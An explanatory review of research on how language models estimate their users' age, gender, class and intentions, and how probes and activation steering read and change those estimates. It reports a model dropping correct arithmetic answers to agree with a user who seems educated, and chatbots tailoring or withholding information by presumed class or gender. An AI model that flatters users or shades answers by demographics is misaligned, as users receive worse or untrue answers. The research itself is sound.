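# Editing a language model's internal estimates of who its user is and what the user wants

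## How a model's estimate of its user can be read and changed

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People seldom describe themselves to a chatbot, but their messages reveal a lot about them, and the answers often depend on it. For example, a football is brown in the United States but traditionally black and white in Britain. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, use the question of what colour a football is to show that spelling alone can determine the answer, since "color" suggests an American user and "colour" a British one. In this process, which they call implicit personalization, the model infers the user's background from how the user writes the question, then fits the answer to that background.

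A detail like the spelling is a *cue*. A model's *user estimate* is what it internally infers about the user from such cues. (Many papers call this the "user model", which is easy to confuse with the language model itself.) The estimate can cover *user attributes*, such as age, gender, education, income or expertise, and *user intentions*, meaning what the person is trying to achieve with a message or the motive behind it.

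Researchers can read some of these estimates from the numbers a model computes while it processes a conversation. They can also change the estimates and watch whether the answer changes. This leaves the user's words as they were, whereas rewording a prompt gives the model new evidence, according to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025).

### A dashboard for chatbots

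The idea of looking for a user estimate inside a chatbot owes much to *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), a short speculative essay. It starts with an example in Portuguese, in which a speaker usually has to choose a grammatical gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms with one user, even while she was asking for help with clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine forms when she mentioned that she might wear a dress.

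There are two ways to explain the switch. Text about dresses tends to sit near feminine forms, so any good predictor of text would probably make the switch, even a huge table of which words follow which. Or the network might hold something like a feature for the user's gender, which the mention of a dress changed from male to female. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the feature exists, but they could not check and left that to readers at OpenAI.

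Just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, they proposed that chatbots should have a dashboard with a live display of the "User Model" and the "System Model", their names for the network's representations of its user and of itself. They described the argument as tentative and admitted that they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system.

In a 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg would "speculate" that ChatGPT has a model of the user's gender in every language. A project from their laboratory, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), then produced a working prototype that displays a chatbot's estimates of four user attributes. In their revised essay, *Dashboards for AI* (2025), Viégas and Wattenberg made the claim about gender more confidently, writing that ChatGPT "appears to" have such a model.

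### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in sequence. The numbers in the vectors are the model's *activations*. The model computes them anew for each text, using weights, or parameters, that stay fixed after training. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta often used in this research, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

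Each layer does two things to a token's vector *h*. A component called attention gathers information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result for that token alone. Neither replaces what was there. Each adds its output to the running total:

m = h + Attention(h and the earlier tokens' vectors)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

That running total is the *residual stream*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory, because one layer can write information into part of the space and a later layer can read it from there. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 13, it stays in the total and reaches every later layer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) identifies this as the property that makes such edits possible.

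The model predicts the next token from the final token's vector after the last layer. Attention can add information from the whole conversation to that token's vector, so most researchers look for a user estimate at the final token, often at a layer near the middle of the model.

To know what to look for among an activation's 4,096 numbers, nearly all the methods below rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept people would recognise corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (or to a few directions together). On this view there is an "expertise" direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the more expert the model takes the user to be. The hypothesis is a working assumption, and the methods that rely on it work only to the extent that it holds.

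### Reading with a probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations by a weighted sum. For a property with two values, such as expert and novice, the usual form is

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *w*·*h* is the dot product, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The number *b* shifts the threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the model on many labeled conversations, record *h* at one layer, and fit *w* and *b*. Then they test the probe on conversations that were not used in training.

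With thousands of activations and few examples, a probe can find a pattern in almost any set of labels. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, had only 120 messages, and so retrained the probe with the labels shuffled at random. On one model, the best of the shuffled-label probes scored between 0.56 and 0.61, so a probe trained on the real labels has to beat those scores rather than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

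In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction without fitting a classifier. They wrote one set of sentences in the voice of an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in the voice of a beginner. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the beginner average from the expert one to get an expertise vector **e**. To score a new message, they projected its activation h onto **e** by computing h·e/‖e‖, where ‖e‖ is the vector's length.

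### Changing the estimate: steering and ablation

*Steering* means adding a chosen vector while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The vector *v* is often the difference between two class averages, as it is for Fuentes and Mueller, but it can also be the weights *w* of a trained probe. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. An early version of the method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used the difference between the activations for two prompts, one representing a quality such as love and the other its opposite. Fuentes and Mueller steered three models at a middle layer (layer 13 in Llama-3-8B, for example). They report that adding the expertise vector raised the reading level of answers to professional questions, and subtracting it lowered the level.

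Strengths from different papers can't be compared directly, because some researchers scale *v* to length 1 first and others leave it at its natural length. An α of 4 can therefore be a weak edit in one paper and a strong one in another. Too strong an edit also ruins the text, so most studies search for a usable range.

*Ablation* removes what lies along a direction and adds nothing in its place. For a vector *v* of length 1:

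h' = h − v(v·h)

The dot product v·h measures how far the activation extends along *v*, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model had only two activations per token and a researcher wanted to read its estimate of the user's expertise. The activations average (5, 4) on messages from experts and (1, 1) on messages from novices. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.8, 0.6). The experts average 6.4 along v and the novices average 1.4. The halfway point is 3.9, so a simple probe is p = σ(v·h − 3.9).

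Now a new message produces the activation (2, 1). Its reading along *v* is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, well on the novice side. The researcher steers it with α = 4, and separately ablates it:

| | Activation | Reading along v | Probe: probability of "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 15% |
| Steered, α = 4 | (5.2, 3.4) | 6.2 | 91% |
| Ablated | (0.24, −0.32) | 0 | 2% |

Steering has the intended effect. In the ablated row, surprisingly, the probe gives a *higher* probability that the user is a novice, even though the researcher has deleted the model's information about expertise. This happens because ablation sets the reading to 0, while the probe's neutral point is 3.9. An expert's message at (5, 4) would also get a reading of 0, and the probe would give a 2% probability that its writer is an expert. Ablation therefore makes experts and novices look alike to the probe,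 but it does not make the estimate neutral.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, use an adjustable version of removal, h' = h − αv(v·h), and test strengths (α) up to 5. Setting α = 1 removes the component along *v* exactly. At α = 5, the component changes sign and grows to four times its original size, so the 2.2 in the example would become −8.8. This is closer to steering strongly in the opposite direction than to removal.

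Neither edit changes anything at right angles to *v*, but other attributes may not be stored at right angles to it. If the toy model stored the user's age in its first number, steering for expertise would have moved that number from 2 to 5.2 and so also raised the model's estimate of the user's age. An unintended change to another attribute is called *leakage*.

Researchers also check whether the effect depends on the chosen direction or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. They do this with a *random control*, an edit of the same size in an arbitrary direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so a random edit of size 4 would shift the expertise reading by only about 0.06. If the random edit changes the answers as much as the real edit does, the real edit's effect is not evidence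 that the expertise direction matters.

### What a probe might be reading

Suppose a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce" and then asks for holiday ideas, but he inherited the car and is broke. This example involves four different things.

His *true attribute* is a low income. The *stated estimate* is the model's answer when he asks it directly how much he earns, which may be a polite refusal to guess. The *revealed belief* is the attribute that its other answers assume. If it suggests only five-star resorts for his holiday, it is treating him as rich. The activations may contain no estimate of him at all, only a *trace of the wording*, because the name of an expensive car changes them regardless of who owns the car.

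A model's estimate of its user can be far from the truth. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave 8,011 real conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and asked it to guess seven facts about each user. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. On five of the seven facts, it did no better than a rule that always picks the most common group. Probes on two smaller models beat such baselines in some of the later layers, but their scores were low. These results are useful evidence that a model can learn little about its user from one conversation. They are weaker evidence about the model's estimates, because the probes learned to predict who the users really were. A model with a firm but mistaken estimate of its user would do as badly on that test as a model with no estimate.

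*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's revealed belief about the user as its standard, rather than the truth. It draws out that belief with follow-up questions whose answers depend on the attribute. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for who the model believes the user to be, whether or not the belief is correct. But it asks the model multiple-choice questions about the user, which yields a stated estimate. The two papers therefore measure different things, though both call them "belief".

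Traces of wording are the hardest alternative explanation for a probe's response to rule out. Viégas and Wattenberg tried to rule them out for income in a talk, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (2024). They compared their probe's response to "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with its response to a sentence in which George reports that his friend has one, then repeated the comparison for a list of brands from Kia upwards. A probe that reacts to brand names should respond to both sentences alike, while one that reads an estimate of the user should respond mainly to the first. They counted the outcome as support for a user estimate. The comparison rules out the brand name alone as an explanation, but the probe could still have learned to detect "I have" combined with an expensive brand. Even so, tracking who owns the car is much of what an estimate of the user would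 have to do.

Holmov and colleagues trained probes on artificial prompts that open with an explicit cue about the user, a common design. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more prompts of that kind, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Natural conversations are messier in other ways too, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, near-perfect accuracy on staged cues is weak evidence that a probe will work on ordinary conversation.

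As another check, Kwon trains a second classifier on only the words in each message and tests both classifiers on phrasings that neither was trained on. If word counts predict as well as the activations do, there is no reason to conclude that the activations encode more than the wording. Even a careful design can fail to separate an inference about the user from the effect of the words themselves. Yan and colleagues compared conversations that hint at the user's race, gender or age with matched neutral ones, but they acknowledge that the hints also introduce new topics. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get different film recommendations because the model has inferred an identity, or because the conversation is now partly about Kwanzaa.

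Choi and colleagues also point out that finding information in the activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it when it writes the answer. They therefore say that a reading of the user estimate should agree with how the model behaves. Changing the estimate should also change the behaviour to match, which can only be tested with an edit.

### Intentions, and the model's own character

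A model could estimate all of a user's attributes correctly and still misjudge what the user wants. Attributes such as age and education stay the same from one message to the next, but intentions can change. In Kwon's example, someone shares a birdhouse they have just built. The same person might want congratulations today and blunt criticism tomorrow, even if both messages end with the same words.

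The line between who a user is and what the user wants is blurry. Holmov and colleagues list traits such as truth-seeking intent alongside gender and continent, and use one method for all of them.

A user estimate is also different from the character the model has taken on, which is why the 2023 dashboard had two displays. Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate both with an exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone "You have not been a good user", which suggests a judgment of the user, and then "I have been a good Bing", which suggests a picture of itself. Their System Model includes anything internal that shapes the system's overall behaviour, such as whether it is currently writing fiction or fact.

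People who edit activations can easily confuse a change in the model's estimate of its user with a change in how the model itself writes. Fuentes and Mueller built their expertise vector from sentences in which a person claims to be an expert. Adding it might make the model take the user for an expert, or it might make the model write like one, and the answers would get more technical in both cases.

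### Why outsiders need open-weight models

All of these methods require reading the vector *h*, and the edits also require replacing it with *h'* before the next layer runs. A company can do this with its own models. Outsiders can do it only with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them on their own machines. Kwon notes that frontier systems don't give outsiders this kind of access and only let them send and receive text.

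Researchers without access to a model's internals can vary the prompt instead. In 2024, Jin and colleagues considered it beyond current interpretability research to locate a model's idea of the user's background and intervene on it, so they produced pairs of questions with the same meaning, written in the styles of two different kinds of user, and compared the answers. This method works on any chatbot, but the wording changes along with the presumed user, so the wording itself could explain any difference in the answers.

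Even when a model's weights are published, researchers still have to pay for computing. Neplenbroek and colleagues ran probes on models of 8 and 12 billion parameters but left out a third, with 27 billion, for lack of resources. The models in these studies are therefore small or medium-sized. Fuentes and Mueller's smallest has 2 billion parameters, and the largest that Choi and colleagues examined has 70 billion. Kwon expects the basic pattern, in which a model represents an intention before acting on it, to carry over to closed systems, but only the companies that run those systems can check.

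## The Harvard dashboard: editing age, gender, education and social class

Viégas, Wattenberg and their colleagues at Harvard named their dashboard prototype TalkTuner. Beside an ordinary chat window, it shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence score for each, and the user can change any estimate. The chatbot is LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023 and that is old and weak by today's standards. The details of the 2024 study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, still matter because later researchers have reused its conversations, probes and steering method.

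### Invented users

Training a probe requires labeled examples, and real conversations labeled with the user's age or income are scarce. The Harvard team therefore had two models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself, play users with a given attribute. The attributes were age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (male or female), education (some schooling, high school, or college or more) and social class (lower, middle or upper). The team at first included non-binary users but dropped them, partly because the generated conversations and the classifiers trained on them confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

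A model that plays a lower-class user writes what it has learned to associate with lower-class people, so its text is bound to contain stereotypes. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) reports that participants in an interpretability workshop noted that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and asked for studies of real conversations. Stereotypes are a serious defect in data used to find out who users really are, but they do less harm when the aim is to find out what a model assumes about its users, because LLaMa2Chat may well apply the same stereotypes when it answers users as when it plays them.

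### One probe to read, another to steer

The team trained two sets of probes on these conversations. For the *reading probes*, they ended each conversation with an unfinished remark by the chatbot, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at the remark's last token. The next word would have to be an age, so the model should combine its information about the user's age at this point. For the *control probes*, they added no remark and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to write a real reply.

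Each probe separates one group from the rest, so there are four for age. On conversations not used in training, the reading probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the attribute, and the control probes between 0.91 and 0.96.

The team steered the model towards a group by adding the weight vector of that group's probe to the residual stream at layers 20 to 29 of 40. The ten additions accumulate, so the total edit is much larger than an edit at a single layer with the same α. The team then asked the model 30 questions per attribute and checked whether its answers changed to suit the intended kind of user. The edits succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes and on 80% to 93% with the reading probes. Each question counts for about three percentage points, so the gap is a few answers per attribute. Still, the control probes did at least as well as the reading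 probes on all four attributes, even though they were less accurate at reading those attributes.

In the most often quoted example, the user asks about flights to Hawaii. The model offered direct flights when steered towards an upper-class user, and only connecting flights when steered towards a lower-class one. Direct flights exist whatever the passenger's income, and a user who never hears of them can't decide whether to pay for one, though suggesting a cheaper flight might be considerate. Wattenberg told Weaver that the same system gives "diametrically opposed answers depending solely on who the user is".

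As the team added more of the "upper class" vector, the model recommended increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments. This gradual response is better evidence than a single changed answer, because an edit that merely disrupted the model would not be expected to raise prices step by step.

### Why the better reader was the worse editor

The two sets of probes were trained on activations from different points in the conversation. One set used the end of "I think the age of this user is", where the model is about to name an age and the activations should contain a lot that helps it choose the right word. Normal replies don't begin with that phrase. The control probes used the end of a user's message, which is much closer to the conditions in which the edit has to work.

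A probe that is good for reading an estimate can also be bad for steering it, even when both happen at the same point. In a made-up example, a model stores two numbers: its estimate of the user's income plus the length of the message, and the length of the message alone. A good probe subtracts the second from the first to get the income estimate, but the later layers use only the first number to write the answer. The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71), so an edit of size 4 raises the first number by 2.8 and lowers the second by 2.8, which is wasted or does damage elsewhere. If rich and poor users write messages of the same length, the difference between their average activations lies only along the first number, so an edit of size 4 in that direction raises it by the full 4.

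*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that something like this happens in real models, where ordinary probes pick up directions that predict a concept but have little effect on what the model writes. Restricting the probes to directions that do affect the output improved steering substantially, especially in early and middle layers, and the probes kept most of their ability to detect the concept. The restricted probes often steered about as well as a simple difference between averages.

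The direction that best separates cases can be much worse for steering than another direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies a different question, which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, and uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for its steering experiments. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases gave a success score of only 0.156 and introduced refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, reached 0.530. In the same experiments, an edit with another probe got a raw automatic score of 0.276, which was meaningless because 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops.

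### What nineteen people did with the dashboard

The Harvard team asked 19 people to chat with the system. Participants could watch the model's estimates of them change after each turn, change an attribute themselves, and have the model answer again. Choosing "male", for instance, could lead the model to suggest more masculine clothes.

The estimates improved as the conversations went on. After six turns they were right about the participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Unlike the scores on role-played conversations, this figure comes from real people. But there were few participants, and if most were college-educated adults, a probe that always guessed "adult" and "college or more" would do well on two of the three attributes.

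In interviews afterwards, eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had such estimates or that the estimates were so accurate. Nine found the dashboard engaging, seven said it made the system more transparent, and eleven enjoyed using it and wanted to use one again. Others had mixed feelings. One said that having to set the control to "low" by hand "might be a little bit discomforting" for a person of low socioeconomic status. Weaver quotes another user, who said that "if the user model was always there, I'd rather see it".

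People trusted the chatbot more when its estimates of them were accurate, and less after they saw how it used those estimates. Some noticed that it gave women shorter and less detailed answers than it gave men. These individual observations can't show how common such differences are, especially since a chatbot's answers usually vary a little even when the question is the same. But the controls gave people a way to look for bias that they would not otherwise have had.

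### The same edits in other chatbots

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the work from LLaMa2Chat to several open-weight chatbots. They used causal mediation analysis to test whether a user's attribute affects the chatbot's answer through the model's estimate of the user.

They tested the two halves of the chain separately. For the first half, they measured how a role-played user's attribute changes a probe's reading, and they deleted individual words from the user's messages to see how much each one contributed. For the second half, they kept the conversation the same, edited the activations, and compared the answers to 120 requests. The edits changed the answers in every model they tested and had the same effects as stating the attribute in the prompt. Almost any disturbance can change an answer, but an arbitrary one is much less likely to change it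 in the same way as telling the model who is asking.

Even so, these two findings don't establish how much of a cue's ordinary effect on the answer passes through the estimate. Mentioning a pension might shift the "older adult" reading, and shifting that reading might change the answer, even if most of the mention's effect doesn't depend on the reading. Chen and colleagues describe the analysis as delicate because the cues are subtle and other things vary along with them.

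The researchers also tested their probes on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their own gender. The probes, trained only on invented users, identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time. This is the best evidence that the gender probe, at least, picks up something that isn't specific to role-play.

### When the user changes in mid-conversation

If a model keeps an estimate of its user, it should update that estimate when somebody else takes over the keyboard. An amateur project, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 28 layers. Its author trained age probes on 600 of the Harvard team's conversations, again ending each one with "I think the age of this user is". Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 96 new conversations in which the first two user messages fit one age group and the next three fit another. In half of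 them, the first user announces the change ("My mom is taking over the computer"). In the other half, the new user starts typing without any announcement.

When the user announced the change, the probe at layer 20 switched to the new age group almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took zero to two turns on average, depending on the new age group, and the switch to adolescent was always immediate.

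The model's stated estimate was much worse. When the author asked it directly for the user's age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age. It also did badly when asked for a code word that stood for the right group. Steering towards the correct group raised the scores on both tasks, and steering away lowered the code-word score. The author took this to mean that steering helps the model use information it already has. There is a simpler explanation for the gain on the direct question. The probe was trained at the point where the model was about to name an age group, so its direction may partly represent the word the model is about to say, such as "adult" or "child". Adding that direction would then make the word more likely, whether or not the model had inferred anything about the user.

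Steering had a less convincing effect on ordinary answers. When asked for tips on managing money, a model steered towards a child user still recommended automatic savings and paying off high-interest debt first.

A commenter on the project worried about "probe leakage from the elicitation prompt and topic", and asked how the probe performs on other kinds of conversation. Leakage here means that the probe gets its answer from something other than an estimate of the user, not that an edit affects other attributes. The example conversations show why the worry is reasonable. In one, a child asks about a teddy bear and a flying brontosaurus, and then an adult asks for a memo about third-quarter project deadlines. A probe that could only tell toys from office work would still switch when the user changed. To separate the two explanations, the new user would have to continue the old topic. The mother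 who asks for dinosaur activities for her six-year-old comes close to this, but she has also said who she is.

### Word counts do about as well

The same worry applies to the original study, and Garg quantified it in *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026). Garg tested how well the Harvard team's labels could be predicted from the text alone, without a language model. Garg counted the single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters in each conversation, gave less weight to those that appear in many conversations, and fitted a simple classifier to the result. The data were the conversations the team had released, between 2,900 and 4,500 for each attribute.

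| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Word counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Social class | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the word-count classifier, and every control probe scores slightly below it. The classifier does just as well with only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues are in what the invented users write. Some of these clues have little to do with the attribute being predicted. When Garg trained the classifier on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by LLaMa2Chat, its score fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for social class, because it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when playing a woman or a child.

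Garg's general proposal is to judge a probe by how much of the available room it fills:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the simple text classifier's score, and the ceiling is the best possible score, here 1. For gender, the floor is 0.92, and the probe closes about a quarter of the remaining 0.08 gap. For education, the fraction is negative because the probe scores below the floor. Garg gives these figures little weight, since the gap is so small that a difference of one or two points is a large fraction of it.

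Some well-known probes pass this test. Other researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons between numbers, then tested them on translations from Spanish. Word counts scored 0.49 on the translations, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.97. Wording learned from sentences about numbers doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have found something that word counts miss. The Harvard data included no comparable test.

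Garg undermines the argument that if a probe reads the user's age with 98% accuracy, the model has worked out the user's age. The invented users reveal who they are in nearly every conversation, so a probe could reach 98% from traces of the wording alone, even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its user. Garg is careful not to claim that the model has no estimate, since these accuracies can't show whether it has one.

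Probes have had mixed results on real conversations, which are a harder test. The best probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on such conversations scored about 0.4 when choosing among all the groups in the data and about 0.7 when choosing between two groups of equal size, on a scale where 1 is perfect and each group counts equally. Holmov and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved from staged cues to natural conversation. The 89.5% result on Reddit comments is more encouraging, but it covers only gender, and it would be stronger evidence if it were compared with the result of a word-count classifier trained on the same invented users.

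Small changes of wording also suggest that these probes can react to the literal words in a message. *What gives you away*, a 2026 blog post, used probes in the Harvard style on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to compare 520 pairs of messages that differ in one feature. Adding one emoji changed the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. A neutral question read as male with a probability of 0.94, and "My husband and I" raised that to 0.97. Most people who write "my husband and I" are women, so an estimate of the user's gender should have moved toward female. The probe seems to have reacted to "husband" as a word for a man, but "I have a husband" read as female, so the reading doesn't depend on that word alone.

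### Whether the steering results survive

Garg did not test steering, and word counts can't explain it as they explain accuracy, because the conversation is the same with and without the edit. The difference in the answers has to come from the added vector. It is still true that adding the "upper class" vector makes LLaMa2Chat recommend more expensive cars. The control probes steered better than the reading probes, even though they predict the attributes slightly less accurately than word counts do.

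The criticism does make it less certain what the vector represents. Invented lower-class users presumably talk a lot about budgets and bargains. If the probe learned to detect such talk, its weight vector would represent "this conversation is about saving money", and adding it might have much the same effect as adding the word "cheap" to the prompt. The model would then suggest cheaper flights without any estimate of who the user is. This could explain the examples with flights, apartments and cars, because in each of them price is both the likely clue and the measured result.

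Some evidence suggests that the topic of a conversation can have this kind of effect. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary to real conversations, the models recommended higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of budgets or looking for a job. Individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000, while the two demographic groups furthest apart differed by only about $360 on average where the differences were statistically significant. The models may have assumed, rightly or wrongly, that users who discussed luxury travel were rich, and the data don't settle whether they did. But real demographic groups received much more similar answers than the steering examples would suggest.

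An edit that works against a cue is more informative, because the edit and the words then push the answer in opposite directions. In one example from the emoji post, a user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji at the end switches the gender reading from male to female, and the answer turns to anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards male, the talk of anxiety disappeared. So in this case the emoji's effect on the answer seems to depend on the direction that the probe found. This is a single conversation, and the author warns against generalising from it.

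*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, another blog post from 2026, reports the most telling test, which uses the original model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, and an outcome unrelated to price. The model has already solved a school arithmetic problem correctly. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each, which makes $18. The user then says the answer is 22, without giving a reason. Over 1,000 such problems, the unedited model abandoned its correct answer 62% of the time. The rate rose to 97% when the model was steered towards a college-educated user and fell to 39% when it was steered the opposite way. A random control made no difference.

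The next test reversed the roles, so that the model had made the mistake and the user was right. The unedited model accepted the correction 86% of the time. Editing its estimate of the user to "educated" raised this to 99.5%, and editing it to "uneducated" lowered it to 64%. With the random control, the figure was 85%. So the edit changes how often the model gives way to the user, whether or not the user is right.

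Vocabulary alone does not easily explain these results. There is no obvious reason why a vector that represented only long words and academic topics would make a model give up a correct sum, whereas deferring to people who seem educated is common in the human writing that models learn from. Another possibility is that the chatbot in the invented conversations was more agreeable towards college-educated users. If so, the education vector could contain some of that agreeableness, and adding it would make the model give way directly, without using an estimate of who is objecting. Only more general tests of an edit can address this possibility.

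## Film recommendations: removing the trace of an identity the user never stated

The Harvard team's invented users revealed their identities through stereotypes, so a probe trained on their conversations may have learned the stereotypes, not the model's estimate. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated the two by training probes only on introductions, such as "Hi, I am an asian man" or a plain "Hello", and then checking how the readings changed when the user talked about miso soup.

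### A man who asks about clothing design

The user's side of each conversation comes from templates. After the introduction, the user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The items are neutral, such as bread or watching movies, or stereotypical of some group. The researchers took most of their 404 stereotypical items from social science articles. They ran 14,000 conversations with three open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Their probes had an extra option, "no information", for users who had revealed nothing.

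When the user gave no identity but the conversation included stereotypically Asian items, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama, the rate was 24.6%, compared with zero. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked "What is my race?", but less direct requests revealed more. For example, when the user asked for a story about visiting a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

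The stereotypes moved Gemma's probe much further than Llama's, but they showed up more often in Llama's answers. On five indirect requests of this kind, Llama named the Asian group alone in 25.8% of its answers and Gemma in 0.2%. The researchers counted keywords, which missed answers where Gemma mentioned Lunar New Year but not the user's race, so the real gap is probably smaller. Some probe readings were also plainly wrong. After neutral talk about bread and water, Gemma's age probe read "child" every time and Llama's did so 90% of the time.

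Miso soup never appeared in the probes' training data, so they can't simply have learned which words go with which group. Their readings could still partly reflect the wording, though. Like the Harvard team, Neplenbroek and colleagues read the activations after an unfinished remark, "I think the race of this user is", and a mention of miso soup could make "Asian" a more likely next word there even if the model had no internal estimate of who the user is.

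In some tests, the user's interests conflicted with stereotypes about their stated identity. For example, a user might say that he is a man and then ask about clothing design. A plain statement should count for more than a hobby, but in Gemma's estimates it often didn't. For non-binary users, white users and anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe classified the user as the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and as the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Llama's estimates matched most stated identities, but when women talked about stereotypically male interests, its probe classified them as male 38.6% of the time.

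To correct this, the team steered each model towards the group that the user had stated by adding the probe's weights at ten layers. For men with stereotypically female interests, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only the male group rose from 46.4% to 81.4%, and the share that mentioned only the female group fell from 8.6% to zero. But counting mentions doesn't show whether steering corrected the model's estimate of the user or just made certain words more likely. At very high strengths, Gemma's story about a male user's hobby broke down into endless repetition of the word "son", and "a son" is one of the nine phrases that introduced men in the probe's training data. The probe's weights therefore seem to encode some words associated with being male, as well as whatever they encode about the user.

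Steering towards "no information", which was meant to make a model neutral about users who had not said who they were, mostly failed. After stereotypically Hispanic conversations, the edit raised the share of Llama's indirect answers that named the Hispanic group from 34.3% to 42.0%. The corresponding share for OLMo with Black users rose from 32.5% to 43.8%. Only Gemma improved clearly, and only on gender, by 5 to 7 percentage points. One likely reason is that the probe learned "no information" from bare greetings, and making the activations more like those for a greeting doesn't remove the information added by six rounds of conversation.

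### Fifty pairs of conversations about films

Yan and colleagues tried to remove the trace that an unstated identity leaves on a model's film recommendations. To isolate the effect of identity cues, they had GPT-4o write conversations in matched pairs. In the cued version, each of the user's five turns contains one hint at an identity, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference. In the neutral version, harmless filler replaces the hints, and the assistant's turns keep the same topics. Both versions end with the same request for five films, by title and year only. The researchers wrote 50 pairs for each of nine identities: Black, Asian and White; male and female; child, adolescent, adult and older adult. They ran the pairs on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, set up so that the same conversation always produces the same list.

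Two measures track the change in the list. The first is the distance between the plot summaries of the two sets of films, which detects any change of theme. The second is the share of the five films that GPT-4o associates with the cued identity, minus the same share for the neutral list. One of the researchers labeled 90 films without seeing GPT-4o's answers and agreed with them on 93% for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age, so the age results are less reliable.

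The cues changed the recommendations in four to seven of the nine conditions, depending on the model. Cues that the user was Black or a child affected all five models, while cues that the user was White affected none. The models may already treat an unknown user as White, in which case such cues would add no information.

### Finding where the cue acts

For each pair, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the film request and subtracted one version from the other:

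ΔA = A(cued conversation, request) − A(neutral conversation, request)

They then expressed the length of this difference as a fraction of the activation for the request alone, so that they could average across layers with larger and smaller numbers:

s = ‖ΔA‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

If ΔA had length 12 and the activation for the bare request had length 40, *s* would be 0.3. *s* measures how far the cues moved the activation but not in which direction.

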